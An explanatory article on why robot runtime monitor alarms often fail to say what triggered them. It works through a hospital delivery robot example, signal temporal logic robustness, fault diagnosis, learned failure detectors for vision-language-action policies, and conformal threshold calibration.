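# Robot alarms that cannot say what triggered them

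## What a robot's alarm says and what can be unknown about it

A robot monitor is a program, separate from the robot's controller, that watches the robot while it works and raises an alarm when the robot seems to be breaking a rule or heading for failure. Robots now work in hospital corridors, warehouses and city streets, out of sight of the people responsible for them, and an alarm is often the first sign of trouble those people get. Many monitors reduce all their inputs to one number, so people learn that something went wrong but not what. An alarm is *opaque* when the people who must act on it cannot name its trigger.

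Suppose a delivery robot carrying medicines stops in a hospital corridor, and the remote operator who responds to its alerts sees "norm violation, score 0.93" on her screen. A norm is any rule the robot ought to keep, whether a safety limit, a traffic law or a social expectation. This robot has about forty, such as staying half a metre from people, giving way to beds and keeping out of certain rooms. The camera shows an empty corridor. The operator cannot tell which norm the robot broke, or whether it broke one at all, so she phones the manager on duty, who knows no more than she does. They could restart the robot, send a porter to look, or take the whole fleet out of service, but they have no good reason to prefer any of these.

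### From the corridor to the manager's desk

The chain behind that line runs from observation to score, threshold, alarm, alert, person and decision. Information drops out at nearly every link.

What an alarm can report depends first on what its monitor takes in. *Physical AI*, a survey of robot learning (Gao, Gautam and colleagues, 2026), sorts monitors by their evidence. Some check the machine's health (stale camera frames, overheating, drifting calibration), some check whether the robot behaves consistently and makes progress on its task, and some predict what will happen next. A health check may well raise no alarm when a robot picks up the wrong cup. Other monitors look inside the policy, the learned controller that turns camera images and instructions into movements. A policy built on a large model that takes in images and a written instruction and outputs actions is called a vision-language-action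 model, or VLA. Suppose the hospital robot runs one. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (Agia, 2026) explains that such a policy needs monitoring because small changes in lighting, in the position of an object or in the wording of an instruction can push it outside what its training covered, and its designers may not be able to foresee the resulting failures.

Next the monitor turns its input into a score, which loses much of the information in that input. Say the hospital's monitor adds up three contributions, one for closeness to a person, one for speed and one for how unfamiliar the camera image looks. It subtracts 3 from the total to get x, then converts x to a score between 0 and 1 with the logistic function, 1/(1 + e^(−x)). Contributions of 5.0, 0.4 and 0.2 give x = 2.6 and a score of 0.93, as do contributions of 0.2, 0.4 and 5.0. The operator therefore sees the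 same number whether the robot nearly ran into somebody or its camera picked up a mirror that a cleaner had left against the wall. This example is simplified, but most failure detectors for learned policies do compress their evidence into a single score, as Ahmed, Nag and colleagues (2026) point out in *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features*.

The monitor then compares the score with a threshold. In the monitor that Ahmed and colleagues built, the alarm goes off only once the score has stayed above the threshold for several camera frames in a row, so one noisy frame cannot set it off. Their score also draws on running averages over earlier frames. Both choices are sensible, but they make the alarm come later than its trigger, so an engineer who opens the video at the alarm's timestamp may be looking at the wrong second.

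An alarm prevents nothing by itself, and Gao and colleagues stress that some component needs the authority to intervene. A robot's fallback action is what it does on its own before any person has responded. The hospital robot's fallback action is to stop. Stopping is not always safe, since a legged robot that freezes mid-stride may fall over, and even a wheeled robot can block the way of a patient's bed.

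The software composes an alert, the message that a person will receive. The monitor may well have more information than the alert contains. If it checks forty norms separately, it has a record of which one triggered the alert, but the alert omits this if the message template only has room for "norm violation" and a number. When the operator phones her manager, she escalates the alert, meaning she passes it to someone with more authority (in serious cases, this can be a regulator). Escalation usually adds no information, since the manager can learn only what the operator knows.

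The last step is a decision about how to respond, and a good alarm does not guarantee a good decision. *RESCUE* (2026) evaluates monitors together with the interventions their alarms trigger, because predicting a failure is not enough; it also matters whether the robot could still recover if somebody stepped in at that point.

### Trigger and cause

The trigger is the observation or internal signal that pushed the monitor over its threshold, while the cause is whatever made the robot behave as it did. The two often coincide, and people tend to treat them as the same thing.

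An alarm's trigger can differ from the cause of the stop. Suppose the hospital robot drives past a life-size poster of a nurse at a distance of 40 centimetres. Its person detector marks the poster as a human being, which trips the rule about keeping half a metre from people. The trigger is "person at 40 centimetres", but the cause of the stop is a perception error. This is a false alarm because no norm was at stake, although the rule worked as its author intended. Gao and colleagues point out that a program can check a formal rule perfectly and still go wrong, because the facts it feeds into the formula come from fallible perception.

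A poster of a person could realistically trigger a false alarm. *The EuroCity Persons Dataset* (2018), a benchmark for detecting pedestrians from vehicles, found that detectors often confused depictions, reflections and clothes with real pedestrians with high confidence, even when the figure was large in the image. Detectors have had years to improve since then, so the finding is better evidence that this type of error occurs than of how often it occurs now. A similar error happened in public in the Chinese city of Ningbo, where a camera system for catching jaywalkers displayed the face of the businesswoman Dong Mingzhu on a large street screen. Li, in *Facial recognition snares China’s air con queen Dong Mingzhu for jaywalking*, reports that the system had picked up her face from an advertisement on the side of a moving bus. The traffic police quickly recognised the mistake and deleted the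 picture. Having the picture probably helped, because a score of 0.93 alone would not have shown them what the camera had detected.

The same trigger can also have several causes. Ahmed and colleagues describe a robot arm whose gripper closes short of a bowl. An observer can see the miss but can't tell whether the policy got the bowl's position wrong or chose to close the gripper too early. The two faults need different repairs.

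Whether a person needs to know the trigger or the cause depends on the job. An operator who knows the trigger and can see the poster can get the robot moving again in seconds, but it will stop at the same poster tomorrow. Only someone who knows the cause can prevent that, by retraining the detector or taking the poster down. Agia makes a similar distinction. He writes that monitoring can prevent unsafe outcomes but "does not explain why a policy behaves as it does", and he treats that explanation as a separate problem with separate methods.

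### Four ways for a trigger to be unknown

How opaque an alarm is depends on who is trying to understand it. The cause of the hospital alarm may be unclear to the operator but clear to an engineer with the logs open. People who say that nobody knows what set off an alarm could mean any of the following.

- Nobody recorded it. The monitor computed its score, kept the number and discarded the images. The remedy is a log that saves the monitor's inputs around every alarm, and someone has to set it up beforehand.
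- The log holds it, but it has no human name. This happens with monitors that read a policy's internal activity. As Ahmed and colleagues explain, a network represents far more quantities than it has coordinates, so each coordinate mixes parts of many quantities and none of them means anything as plain as "gripper holding the bowl". The remedy is a method that translates such signals into named concepts, with a test that the names hold on new runs.
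- It has a name, and the name is wrong. The poster alarm would reach the operator as "person too close", which is clear, confident and false. The remedy is to check the label against something independent of the monitor, such as the camera picture.
- Someone knew and did not pass it on. An engineer at the supplier saw the poster on the recording and closed the ticket, or, as after the 2023 crash of a Cruise driverless car in San Francisco, staff had details that regulators did not get. The remedy is a duty to report, with a named sender and recipient.

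Wrong names for a trigger deserve more suspicion than they usually get, because they make the problem look solved. Ahmed and colleagues had a language model write a short note on each failure from the monitor's record. When checked against the simulator, the notes gave the right type of failure for 15 of 48 failures of OpenVLA, a widely used VLA. The notes were mostly accurate about what the monitor had recorded, but the record lacked the concepts needed to tell one type of failure from another. The type of failure is not quite the same as the trigger, but an operator reading a fluent note couldn't tell the two apart.

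A remedy for one of these problems does little for the others. A hospital could pay for excellent tools that interpret the policy's internals and gain nothing, because the supplier's software deletes them after each run. The questions that are easiest to answer should come first, namely whether the inputs from ten past two still exist and who has already looked at them.

### Breaking a norm and failing a task

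The alert in the hospital reported a norm violation, but most research on robot monitors is about whether the robot will fail at its task.

Researchers who study people and robots have long made this distinction. *Systematic analysis of video data from different human–robot interaction studies* found two kinds of error situation in its recordings, technical failures and violations of social norms. In the second kind, the robot departed from the expected script of an encounter or gave the wrong social signals. *Understanding and Resolving Failures in Human-Robot Interaction*, a literature review, reported that almost all the errors researchers had studied were technical failures.

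A robot can finish its task and break a norm while doing it. *WSM-Aware HRI* (Zhang, 2026) gives the example of a robot that successfully navigates into a room with a "Do Not Disturb" sign but intrudes on someone's privacy. *SafeStage* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) calls the physical version of this problem "unsafe success". For example, a robot has to move a coffee can onto a plate while a bottle is leaning on the can. The bottle falls when the robot moves the can, but a conventional checker marks the run as a success because the can is on the plate.

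Such runs are common, at least in simulation. *SafeVLA-Bench* (Fan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) added safety rules to two existing sets of robot tasks without changing the tasks. Fifteen policies succeeded in more than 90% of tabletop runs on average, but each broke at least one rule in 18 to 28% of runs. In the kitchen tasks, 38 to 56% of the *successful* runs broke a rule, depending on the policy. Some of these violations are minor, since pushing an object unrelated to the task more than 5 millimetres can count as one, and the scenes contain no people. Still, a success rate is a poor guide to how well a policy keeps the rules. GR00T-N1.7 succeeded 24.8 percentage points more often than OpenVLA-7B, but a smaller share of its runs were safe (72.0% against 77.4%).

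The gap looks wider for social norms. In *NormAct*, Zhao, Song and colleagues (2026) had three large AI models plan actions for everyday errands in simulated scenes, such as crossing a road or fetching a shared object, without mentioning the norm that applied. The models reached the goal in 67.4% of trials and kept the norm in 24.7%. In 779 of 1,650 trials, they reached the goal but broke the norm. Stating the specific rule raised compliance to 63.8%, so much of the problem was failing to notice that a norm applied. A monitor for social norms would face the same difficulty. The scenes were short and synthetic, and Zhao and colleagues warn that the norms they tested are not universal across cultures.

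Researchers usually grade a monitor by whether its alarms match the outcome of the run. Agia's detector outputs "ok" or "failure" at each moment to indicate whether the policy will fail its task if it continues. A warning counts as correct if the run fails, but only silence does if the run succeeds. Ahmed and colleagues likewise treat any alarm in a successful run as false. *ForesightSafety-VLA* (2026), a safety benchmark, divides runs into four outcomes, and applying the usual grading to them gives an awkward result.

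| Outcome | Task | Safety rules | How the usual test grades an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe success | finished | kept | false |
| Unsafe success | finished | broken | false |
| Safe failure | failed | kept | correct |
| Unsafe failure | failed | broken | correct |

If a monitor correctly raises an alarm when the robot enters the wrong room, but the delivery still arrives, the alarm lowers the monitor's score. The problem probably starts before scoring, because Agia calibrates his detector on successful runs, and Ahmed and colleagues use successful runs as their examples of normal behaviour. If a third or a half of successful runs break a rule, as in the kitchens of Fan and colleagues, a monitor built this way would treat those violations as normal. Neither work was designed to test this, so it is an inference, but it follows fairly directly from the method.

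Published results therefore carry over to norms only in part. The same engineering methods can be used to compute a score while the robot is moving, set a threshold and name internal signals. Some norm violations will also show up as odd behaviour, which a failure detector may catch. But the detection rates do not carry over. Ahmed and colleagues' monitor caught 99% of one policy's task failures in simulation, with false alarms in 3% of successful runs. A hospital cannot tell from those figures how often the same monitor would detect a robot rolling past a "Do Not Disturb" sign.

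## Alarms from written rules

The most direct way to get an alarm about a norm is to write the norm in a formal language and have a program check the robot's data against it while the robot works. Engineers call this runtime verification. An older technique, model checking, examines every behaviour a system could show, which requires a model of the whole system and quickly becomes unmanageable. Runtime verification checks only the current run, so its guarantees are weaker, as the survey *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (2026) points out, but it works on machines too complicated to model in full.

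At each moment such a monitor returns one of three verdicts: kept, broken or undecided. It returns "kept" or "broken" only when nothing that happens later could change the verdict, so it cannot check some rules. It can detect a violation of "Never enter the isolation ward", because a single entry breaks the rule permanently. *Monitors that Learn from Failures*, by Brunello, Della Monica and colleagues, gives "a good state is accessed infinitely often" as an example of a rule that no finite recording can confirm or refute. Similarly, if a robot must keep returning to its charger but has no deadline, the monitor can never rule out a later return. It can check the rule if there is a deadline, such as "at least every two hours".

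Rules with deadlines need a notation for time. Temporal logic adds operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until" to the ordinary "and", "or" and "not". Signal temporal logic (STL) is a version for continuous measurements such as speed that allows explicit time limits. The smallest parts of an STL formula compare a measurement with a threshold. *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control* (2026), a review, uses the robot's distance to the nearest obstacle as its example of such a measurement.

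STL also assigns each formula a number called its robustness, the margin by which the robot keeps or breaks the rule. For a single comparison, the robustness is the distance between the measurement and the limit, positive on the permitted side. "Not" flips the sign. "And" takes the smaller of two values, and "or" takes the larger. "Always" takes the smallest value over a period, and "eventually" takes the largest.

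### A speed rule worked through

Suppose the hospital robot has this norm: whenever a person is nearer than 1.5 metres, its speed must fall to 0.5 metres per second or less within one second. With d for the distance to the nearest person and v for the robot's speed, the formula is

G (d < 1.5 → F≤1 (v ≤ 0.5))

where G means "at every moment", the arrow means "if … then", and F≤1 means "at some moment within the next second". An if-then rule holds when the "if" part is false or the "then" part is true, so its robustness at each moment is the larger of two margins. One margin is d − 1.5, which is positive when nobody is close. The other is the best value that 0.5 − v reaches in the next second. The robot takes a sample every half second.

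| Time (s) | Distance (m) | Speed (m/s) | Distance margin | Best speed margin within 1 s | Robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 | +0.5 | −0.4 | +0.5 |
| 0.5 | 1.2 | 1.0 | −0.3 | −0.2 | **−0.2** |
| 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.9 | −0.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 1.5 | 1.1 | 0.7 | −0.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 2.0 | 1.6 | 0.5 | +0.1 | 0.0 | +0.1 |
| 2.5 | 1.9 | 0.5 | +0.4 | 0.0 | +0.4 |

At 0.5 seconds the person is 1.2 metres away, so the distance margin is −0.3. The robot has until 1.5 seconds to slow down. Its speeds in that window are 1.0, 0.9 and 0.7, which give margins of −0.5, −0.4 and −0.2. The best of these is −0.2, and since it is larger than the distance margin, it is the value for this row. G takes the smallest value in the last column, so the robustness of the whole run is −0.2. The zeros are not breaches, since the norm allows exactly 0.5. In the last two rows the one-second window runs past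 the end of the data, but this can't change the result because the person is already far enough away.

An engineer can trace the −0.2 back to a moment (0.5 seconds), a clause (the speed limit) and the size of the breach (0.2 metres per second too fast). The software could write an alert from this without further analysis: "Person at 1.2 m. Robot had 1 s to slow to 0.5 m/s and only got down to 0.7." That is much more useful than "norm violation, score 0.93".

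The tracing works because a minimum or maximum returns one of its inputs, whereas a sum combines them. Apart from its sign, a robustness value always equals the margin of one particular comparison at one particular sample. But the operator only benefits if the alert includes that comparison. If a monitor joins forty norms with "and" and sends her only the overall minimum, she can't tell what triggered the alarm from −0.2 any more than she could from 0.93.

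The alarm also comes later than the moment it refers to. The robot's obligation began at 0.5 seconds, but the robot could still have slowed down in time until 1.5 seconds, so the monitor had to wait. Brunello and colleagues call this wait the formula's temporal horizon and compute it from the formula's structure. An engineer can also write the rule in terms of the past, so that the monitor raises an alarm if a person was near one second ago and the speed has stayed above 0.5 ever since. *Vision-Based Runtime Monitoring under Varying Specifications using Semantic Latent Representations* (2026) uses formulas about the past because they don't require predicting future states. This makes the check simpler, but the alarm still comes at 1.5 seconds. An earlier alarm requires a monitor that forecasts the robot's movements, and those forecasts can be wrong.

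The calculation also compared −0.3 metres with −0.2 metres per second directly, even though they have different units. Real systems scale their measurements first, often to a range from 0 to 1. Suppose the engineers divide distances by a sensor range of 5 metres and speeds by a top speed of 1 metre per second. The two margins at 0.5 seconds become −0.06 and −0.2, and the robustness of the run becomes −0.06. The verdict is the same, but the robustness now comes from the distance clause. The choice of scale can therefore determine which clause appears to be at fault.

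### Finding the clause or the component

One way to avoid the scaling problem is to list every comparison that contributed to the breach, regardless of the size of its margin. *Online Causation Monitoring of Signal Temporal Logic* (Zhang, An and colleagues, 2023) builds on a diagnosis that returns pairs, each consisting of a comparison and a time. For the hospital rule it would return four pairs: the person was too near at 0.5 seconds, and the robot was too fast at 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5 seconds. Scaling does not affect this list, because the list depends only on the signs of the margins.

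Zhang and colleagues' main concern is a different defect. Under "always", a classic monitor's number can fall but never rise. In their example, a vehicle must stay below a speed of 10. It breaks the limit at time 20, is 5 over by time 30, drops back under at 35, and breaks the limit again from 40 to 45. The classic monitor's value stays at −5 from time 30 onwards, so it shows neither the recovery nor the second breach. A hospital robot that broke a rule badly at eight in the morning could break it slightly all day without changing the number. Zhang and colleagues propose a monitor that marks whether each new instant contributes to a violation, and a second version that measures how far the instant is from contributing to one. In their experiments, this gave more information without much extra computing time.

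A list of comparisons may still be a poor explanation when the recording is long and the rule complicated. In *Trace Diagnostics for Signal-based Temporal Properties*, Boufaied, Menghi and colleagues (2022) worked with the engineers of a satellite whose recordings averaged 438,224 records each. The checking tools returned only "true" or "false", so after a "false" the engineers had to search the recording by hand. With the engineers, the researchers catalogued 34 ways a recording can violate a rule, each with its own diagnosis. For example, one rule requires a signal to contain a short, low spike. If the signal has no spike because it only rises, the diagnosis gives the signal's lowest and highest values and their times.

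The tool finished within a minute for 83.66% of the combinations of recording and rule from the satellite, and gave a diagnosis in 99.84% of those. That speed is enough for an inquiry but probably too slow for an operator whose robot is blocking a corridor. The catalogue is incomplete by design, although each cause in it comes with a proof that it implies a violation. The figures measure how often the tool produced a diagnosis, which is weaker evidence than a test of whether engineers then found the fault faster.

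These methods explain a breach in terms of the signals in the rule, but a technician usually wants to know which part to repair. *Diagnosis of Runtime Property Violations* (Bozzano, Cimatti and colleagues, for the SAFECOMP 2026 safety conference) uses a logical model of how the components work to find the faults that explain a particular violation. A machine often has other faults at the same time. In one example, a switch controls three lights, and the rule is that lights 1 and 2 must be on whenever the switch is on. Lights 1 and 3 are off. Ordinary diagnosis correctly reports both as broken, but light 3 has nothing to do with the violation. The paper's method discards a fault if the rule would still have been violated without it, in a situation as close as possible to the observed one.

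The method was tested on simulated faults in two systems, the electrical circuits of 3 to 12 houses and a power supply with 3 to 5 generators. It removed irrelevant faults from between 24% and 65% of the ordinary diagnoses for the houses, depending on how many houses there were, and from between 76% and 80% of those for the generators. Preparing the model took up to 21 minutes, but each diagnosis then took at most 0.04 seconds, which is fast enough to include the diagnosis in an alert.

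The method has two limitations that matter for robots. It applies to a single moment, so it can't yet handle the one-second deadline in the speed rule. *A Unified Framework for Runtime Verification and Model-Based Diagnosis in LOLA* (2026) partly addresses this with diagnoses that pair each suspect component with a time and can indicate that the fault may lie entirely in the past. The other limitation looks harder to remove. Someone has to write down how each component behaves when it works, which is feasible for a circuit breaker or a wheel brake but not for a learned policy with billions of parameters. A diagnosis could at most identify such a policy as a whole as the source of the fault.

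Leilani Gilpin's reasonableness monitors use a looser test, comparing what a machine reports or plans with general knowledge. *A Self-Monitoring Framework for Opaque Machines* (Gilpin and Kagal, 2019) describes a monitor that combines rules from the Massachusetts driving manual with a database of commonsense facts. It judges whether a description or a planned action is reasonable and builds its explanation from the rules that the reasoning program applied. The monitor judged all 24 driving cases correctly, but the driving test was simple. The cases were every combination of four traffic-light states, three movements and a pedestrian being present or absent, and Gilpin and Kagal expected lower accuracy with more complex rules. The monitor also judged 82 of 100 scene descriptions correctly. Half of them were unreasonable, so guessing would have got about 50 right.

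A hundred people recruited online also rated how convincing 40 of the explanations were, and the average was 3.94 out of 5. The ratings are weak evidence that the explanations were right. The explanations do list the rules the program used, so they are faithful to the monitor in a way that a free-form summary may not be. But an explanation for one of the 18 misjudged descriptions would be just as faithful, and possibly just as convincing.

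### Letting a program write the rules

All of this assumes that someone knew which rules to write. *Interpretable Early Failure Detection via Machine Learning and Trace Checking-based Monitoring* (Brunello, Geatti and colleagues, 2025) instead learns the rules from recordings, each labelled by whether it ended in failure.

The program by Brunello and colleagues starts with 500 random STL formulas and improves them through a process modelled on evolution, swapping parts between formulas, changing some at random and keeping the formulas that do best. A good formula does not fire early in a failing run, fires clearly later on, and stays far from firing on healthy runs. To get earlier warnings, the program then cuts each failing recording just before any formula first fires and searches again in the part before the cut. The researchers prove that, because the formulas look only at the past, the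 monitor can evaluate them directly on the recording, without the enormous intermediate structure that the classical method may need.

The method was tested on hard drives in a data centre, a simulated chemical plant and simulated jet engines. Such tests are usually scored by F1, which combines the share of alarms that were right with the share of failures caught and has a maximum of 1.

| Data | F1, learned formulas | F1, earlier version | Failures caught | False alarm rate |
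|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard drives | 0.61 | 0.60 | 47% | below 1% |
| Chemical plant | 1.00 | 1.00 | 100% | below 1% |
| Jet engines | 0.89 | 0.77 | 86% | 5% |

Brunello, Geatti and colleagues presented the earlier version in *Learning What to Monitor*. On the engines, the new method caught about 34 of 39 failing engines, compared with 25 for the old one, but it raised about three false alarms among 61 healthy engines, compared with at most one. Its warnings came 25 seconds early on average. A neural network from an earlier study caught every failing engine but raised more false alarms, and its F1 score was 0.83. Using readable formulas therefore did not reduce overall accuracy here, though an operator who must not miss a failure might still prefer the network. On the hard drives, more than half of the failures went undetected.

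One of the learned hard-drive rules raises an alarm when a drive has run for more than 28,101.679897568785 hours and has at some point reported about 20 or more uncorrectable errors. The threshold is needlessly precise, but a technician can read the rule, compare it with the manufacturer's documentation and delete it if it makes no sense. Other formulas are much harder to read. One from the chemical plant requires a feed valve's opening to have been at least as large as a second quantity within one window of past time steps nested inside another. Brunello and colleagues offer only "a possible interpretation" of it. The program also kept adding formulas for the plant after detection was already perfect, and it cannot yet remove redundant ones. A pool of hundreds of rules is much harder for a person to understand than a single rule.

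The trigger in a learned rule can also be a symptom of the fault rather than its cause. High core speed precedes failure in the jet engines, but slowing the core would not necessarily fix the engine. None of the three datasets comes from a robot, whose measurements are often the output of a neural network.

### The person who was not there

The 1.2-metre distance in the speed rule depends on the same fallible person detector that mistook a poster for a nurse. A formula can make such a mistake more misleading, because the alert gives a time, a clause and a size of breach that all look exact.

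Because the verdict depends on one reading, a small error in that reading can also suppress an alarm. If the detector had put the person at 1.6 metres at 0.5 seconds and every other sample had stayed the same, the run's robustness would have been 0 and the monitor would have raised no alarm.

The usual reply is that the monitor should also check its inputs. *R2U2* (Rozier and Schumann, 2017) describes a monitoring system for drones and other vehicles that does this. The system checks sensor data against temporal formulas and feeds the results into a Bayesian network, which calculates how probable each possible fault is given the evidence. For one magnetic sensor, six formulas compare its readings with those of other instruments and with the expected data traffic, and the network estimates the probability of each of five faults. An alert built this way could read "person too close, but the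 detector is probably wrong".

*Anomaly Detection Through Explanations* (Gilpin, 2020) extends the idea to a whole vehicle. Each subsystem has its own reasonableness monitor, and another program weighs the monitors' explanations when they conflict. Gilpin tested the system in simulations, including one of the Uber test-car accident, and on driving data with deliberately inserted errors.

This reply is sound but limited. Rozier and Schumann could take their five faults from the sensor's manual, but no manual lists what a person detector will mistake for a nurse. Cross-checking also works only if the other sensors make different mistakes. A thermal camera would help more than a laser scanner, which would also detect something solid 1.2 metres away because the poster hangs on a wall.

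Rules can also be written without the word "person". *Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic* (2026) writes its rules over embeddings, the lists of numbers into which a neural network converts what it perceives. The basic comparison is whether a distance between embeddings is above or below a limit. The engineer doesn't have to build a detector for every concept, and the formula can still be used to find which clause was violated and when. But the robustness in the paper's worked example is −0.019, a distance in a space with no units, so an operator can't picture it as she could a speed 0.2 metres per second too fast.

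### Norms that no sensor measures

"Do not startle patients" is a sensible norm for a hospital robot, but no formula over distances and speeds captures it. An engineer can write substitutes, such as never coming within 2 metres of a patient from behind and never exceeding 0.4 metres per second beside a bed. The robot could follow both rules and still startle a patient who is half asleep, or break one without startling a patient who is watching it.

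The substitutes are still useful if the alert states what was measured, such as "Came within 2 m from behind at 0.6 m/s", which a nurse can judge for herself. An alert that said "Patient startled" would present a guess as a measurement.

A more ambitious answer is to learn the rule from examples. *Mining Specifications for Predictive Safety Monitoring* (2025) addresses safety rules about quantities that the machine cannot observe while it runs. It uses simulated runs to learn short STL formulas that predict violations from the available sensor data. This works where a simulator can supply the hidden quantity. No simulator reliably reproduces when a patient will be startled, so hospital staff would have to label real recordings, including a fair number in which patients were startled. Brunello and colleagues had 148 failing drives to learn from. Their labels also mark failures that end the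 run, whereas a robot that startles someone usually continues its delivery. They say that extending the method to odd behaviour that does not end the run raises unsolved theoretical problems.

Some researchers conclude that certain errors are easier to define without a formula, and *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* covers monitors that work this way as well as formal ones. These monitors can learn normal behaviour from examples, and some read the policy's internal activity. A hospital that uses one for the norm about startling people gets some coverage where it had none, but an engineer can't trace the monitor's alarms to a clause.

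## Alarms from learned scores

Learned monitors are built from recordings of the robot at work instead of written rules. Engineers use them mainly for manipulation, because nobody can list in advance every way that picking up a cup can go wrong. Collecting examples of every failure is also unrealistic. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras and colleagues, 2025) points out that provoking failures can endanger the robot and its surroundings, and that the range of possible failures is too wide to label. Monitors are needed most when the robot does something new. In mid-2025, *SAFE* (Gu, Ju and colleagues) put the success rates of vision-language-action models (VLAs) at 80 to 90% on familiar tasks and 30 to 60% on unfamiliar ones.

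The monitors below all predict task failures, not broken norms. They use different inputs, and each score omits different information.

### Distance from familiar data

Römer and colleagues' monitor, FIPER, computes two scores, one of which measures how unfamiliar the robot's current observation is. The policy converts its camera images into a list of numbers, which two small neural networks then process. One network has random weights that never change, and engineers train the other to reproduce its output on observations from successful runs. The two outputs nearly match on familiar observations and differ more on unfamiliar ones. The score is the distance between them, added up over a window of recent moments so that one odd frame is not enough to trigger an alarm.

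A distance score does not identify what changed. It can rise because someone moved the camera, a block is the wrong size or the table has a new cloth on it. The score is summed over the window, so it also does not show which moment contributed most. And an unfamiliar scene may be harmless, since a policy can often cope with a new tablecloth.

Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues (2026), in *VLA-FAIL*, measure distance without training a network. They take the policy's features, the numbers just before its last layer, and compare them with the features it produced on its training data. Many VLAs start each plan from random noise, which would also affect the features, so the monitor uses the same noise every time. The score is a squared Mahalanobis distance:

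D² = (f − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ)

Here f is the list of current features, μ is their average over the training data, and Σ is a matrix that records how much each feature usually varies and which features vary together. A deviation counts for more in a feature that usually varies little. If two features vary independently, D² is the sum of their squared deviations, with each deviation measured in standard deviations before squaring. D² is 9 if either feature deviates by 3 or −3 and the other by 0.

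A VLA plans several movements ahead, and the monitor computes D² for each planned step and keeps the largest value. As with the temporal formulas, an engineer can trace this maximum back to the step it came from, but D² combines all of that step's features into one number.

### Disagreement about the next movement

FIPER's other score measures how uncertain the policy is about what to do next. Many policies generate movements partly at random, so the monitor can sample several plans for the same observation and compare them. Plans can differ and still succeed, for example when half go left around an obstacle and half go right. FIPER therefore uses entropy, which measures how widely the plans scatter without counting the distance between groups.

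To compute the entropy score, the monitor divides the possible gripper positions along each axis into bins and counts the plans in each. If p is the share of plans in a bin, the entropy is −Σ p log₂ p. With 32 plans, an even split between two bins gives 1 bit, and an even spread over eight bins gives 3 bits. FIPER adds up the entropies over the planned steps and over a window of recent moments. The total doesn't show in what way the plans differ. FIPER raises an alarm only if both the unfamiliarity score and the entropy score exceed their thresholds.

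Sentinel, an older monitor that Agia and his co-workers presented in 2024, also checked for disagreement. A policy typically carries out only the first part of a plan before making a new one, so consecutive plans overlap in time. Sentinel compared batches of plans on the overlap, since a policy whose plans keep changing is probably failing. To catch robots that consistently do the wrong thing, it also used a vision-language model, which answers questions about images, to judge whether the task was making progress.

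Römer and colleagues criticise both parts of Sentinel. They argue that vision-language models are slow and raise alarms only once an error is visible. The other part, a consistency score, accumulates over the whole run, and in their tests scores of this type picked out failed runs mainly because failed runs last longer.

Seligmann and colleagues keep the idea but compare single plans instead of batches, which adds only 1 to 3 milliseconds to each planning step. Their monitor averages the mismatch between the old and new plans over the gripper's three coordinates, adjusts it for speed and smooths the result:

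new score = 0.9 × old score + 0.1 × current mismatch

This smoothing makes it harder to tell when the trigger occurred. In a long run, almost half of the score comes from comparisons at least seven planning steps old, because 0.9⁷ is about 0.48. The monitor raises an alarm if either this score or D² reaches its threshold.

Seligmann and colleagues acknowledge that their method can miss failures in which the policy's features and plans both stay consistent, such as stopping confidently or ignoring an instruction. A hospital robot that drives smoothly to the wrong ward might well go unnoticed. They suggest adding a vision-language model for such cases, much as Sentinel did.

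### Learning from failed runs

SAFE, the monitor by Gu and colleagues, learns from failures as well as successes. It converts the activity in the policy's last layer into one number. Each training run needs only the label "succeeded" or "failed", so nobody has to mark when it went wrong. One version of SAFE gives each moment a value between 0 and 1 and adds these values up, so its score can only rise. The other has a memory of earlier moments and returns a score between 0 and 1.

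Gu and colleagues found that when a VLA was failing, its internal activity moved into the same region, which they call the "failure zone", whatever the task. This explains why SAFE can detect failures in tasks it was not trained on. It also means that the alarm doesn't show what kind of failure occurred, because a dropped pot and a badly aimed insertion get similar scores.

Training favors scores that don't identify the cause of a failure, because the labels don't record it. Gao and colleagues describe a gripper that closes without securing a cup, perhaps because the estimate of the cup's position was out of date, the grasp was unsuitable or the movement came too late. A run with any of these causes would have the label "failed". A classifier that gave all three runs the highest possible score would match their labels perfectly, but its score wouldn't show which cause was responsible.

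Liu, Qing and colleagues (2026), in *ReAP*, add a forecast. One branch of their monitor, the detector, condenses the current camera images into a short summary and computes a risk between 0 and 1 from it. The other branch, the predictor, takes the same summary together with the movements the policy is about to make. It calculates what the summary will look like after those movements, usually ten control steps later, and computes the risk of that predicted summary. The monitor raises an alarm if either risk reaches its threshold. The planned movements do matter to the forecast. When Liu and colleagues replaced them with movements from another run of the same task, the predictor's balanced accuracy fell from 0.76 to 0.67. (Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of failures caught and the share of successful runs without a false alarm, so guessing scores 0.5.)

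ReAP is trained to give a score of 0 throughout a successful run and, in a failed run, a score that rises in a straight line from 0 at the start to 1 at the end. A score of 0.93 therefore means roughly "this looks like the last part of a failed run", not a 93% chance of failure.

### Setting the threshold from successful runs

Most of these monitors get their thresholds from conformal calibration, which needs only successful runs. In the simplest version, engineers record n successful runs, note the highest score in each and sort these n values from smallest to largest. They choose α, the share of successful runs in which they will accept a false alarm. The threshold is the k-th smallest value, where

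k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉

and the brackets mean rounding up.

Suppose the hospital records nine successful deliveries with highest scores of 0.31, 0.38, 0.42, 0.47, 0.55, 0.58, 0.66, 0.74 and 0.89, and accepts false alarms in 20% of successful runs. Then k = ⌈10 × 0.8⌉ = 8, so the threshold is the eighth-lowest score, 0.74. If the robot makes a tenth successful delivery under the same conditions, its highest score is equally likely to rank anywhere from first to tenth among the ten runs. It exceeds 0.74 only if it ranks in the top two, which has a 20% chance of happening.

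The guarantee is that a new successful run has a probability of at most α of ever setting off an alarm. It holds for any score, even a useless one. It does not ensure that the monitor catches failures, since a monitor that never raised an alarm would satisfy it.

Stricter limits need more runs. With nine runs and α = 0.05, k is 10, but there are only nine values. A 5% limit needs at least 19 successful runs, and a 1% limit needs at least 99. Römer and colleagues calibrated on ten runs for each physical task and averaged their results over limits from 1% to 10%. By this formula, ten runs are enough for the 10% limit but not for any stricter one.

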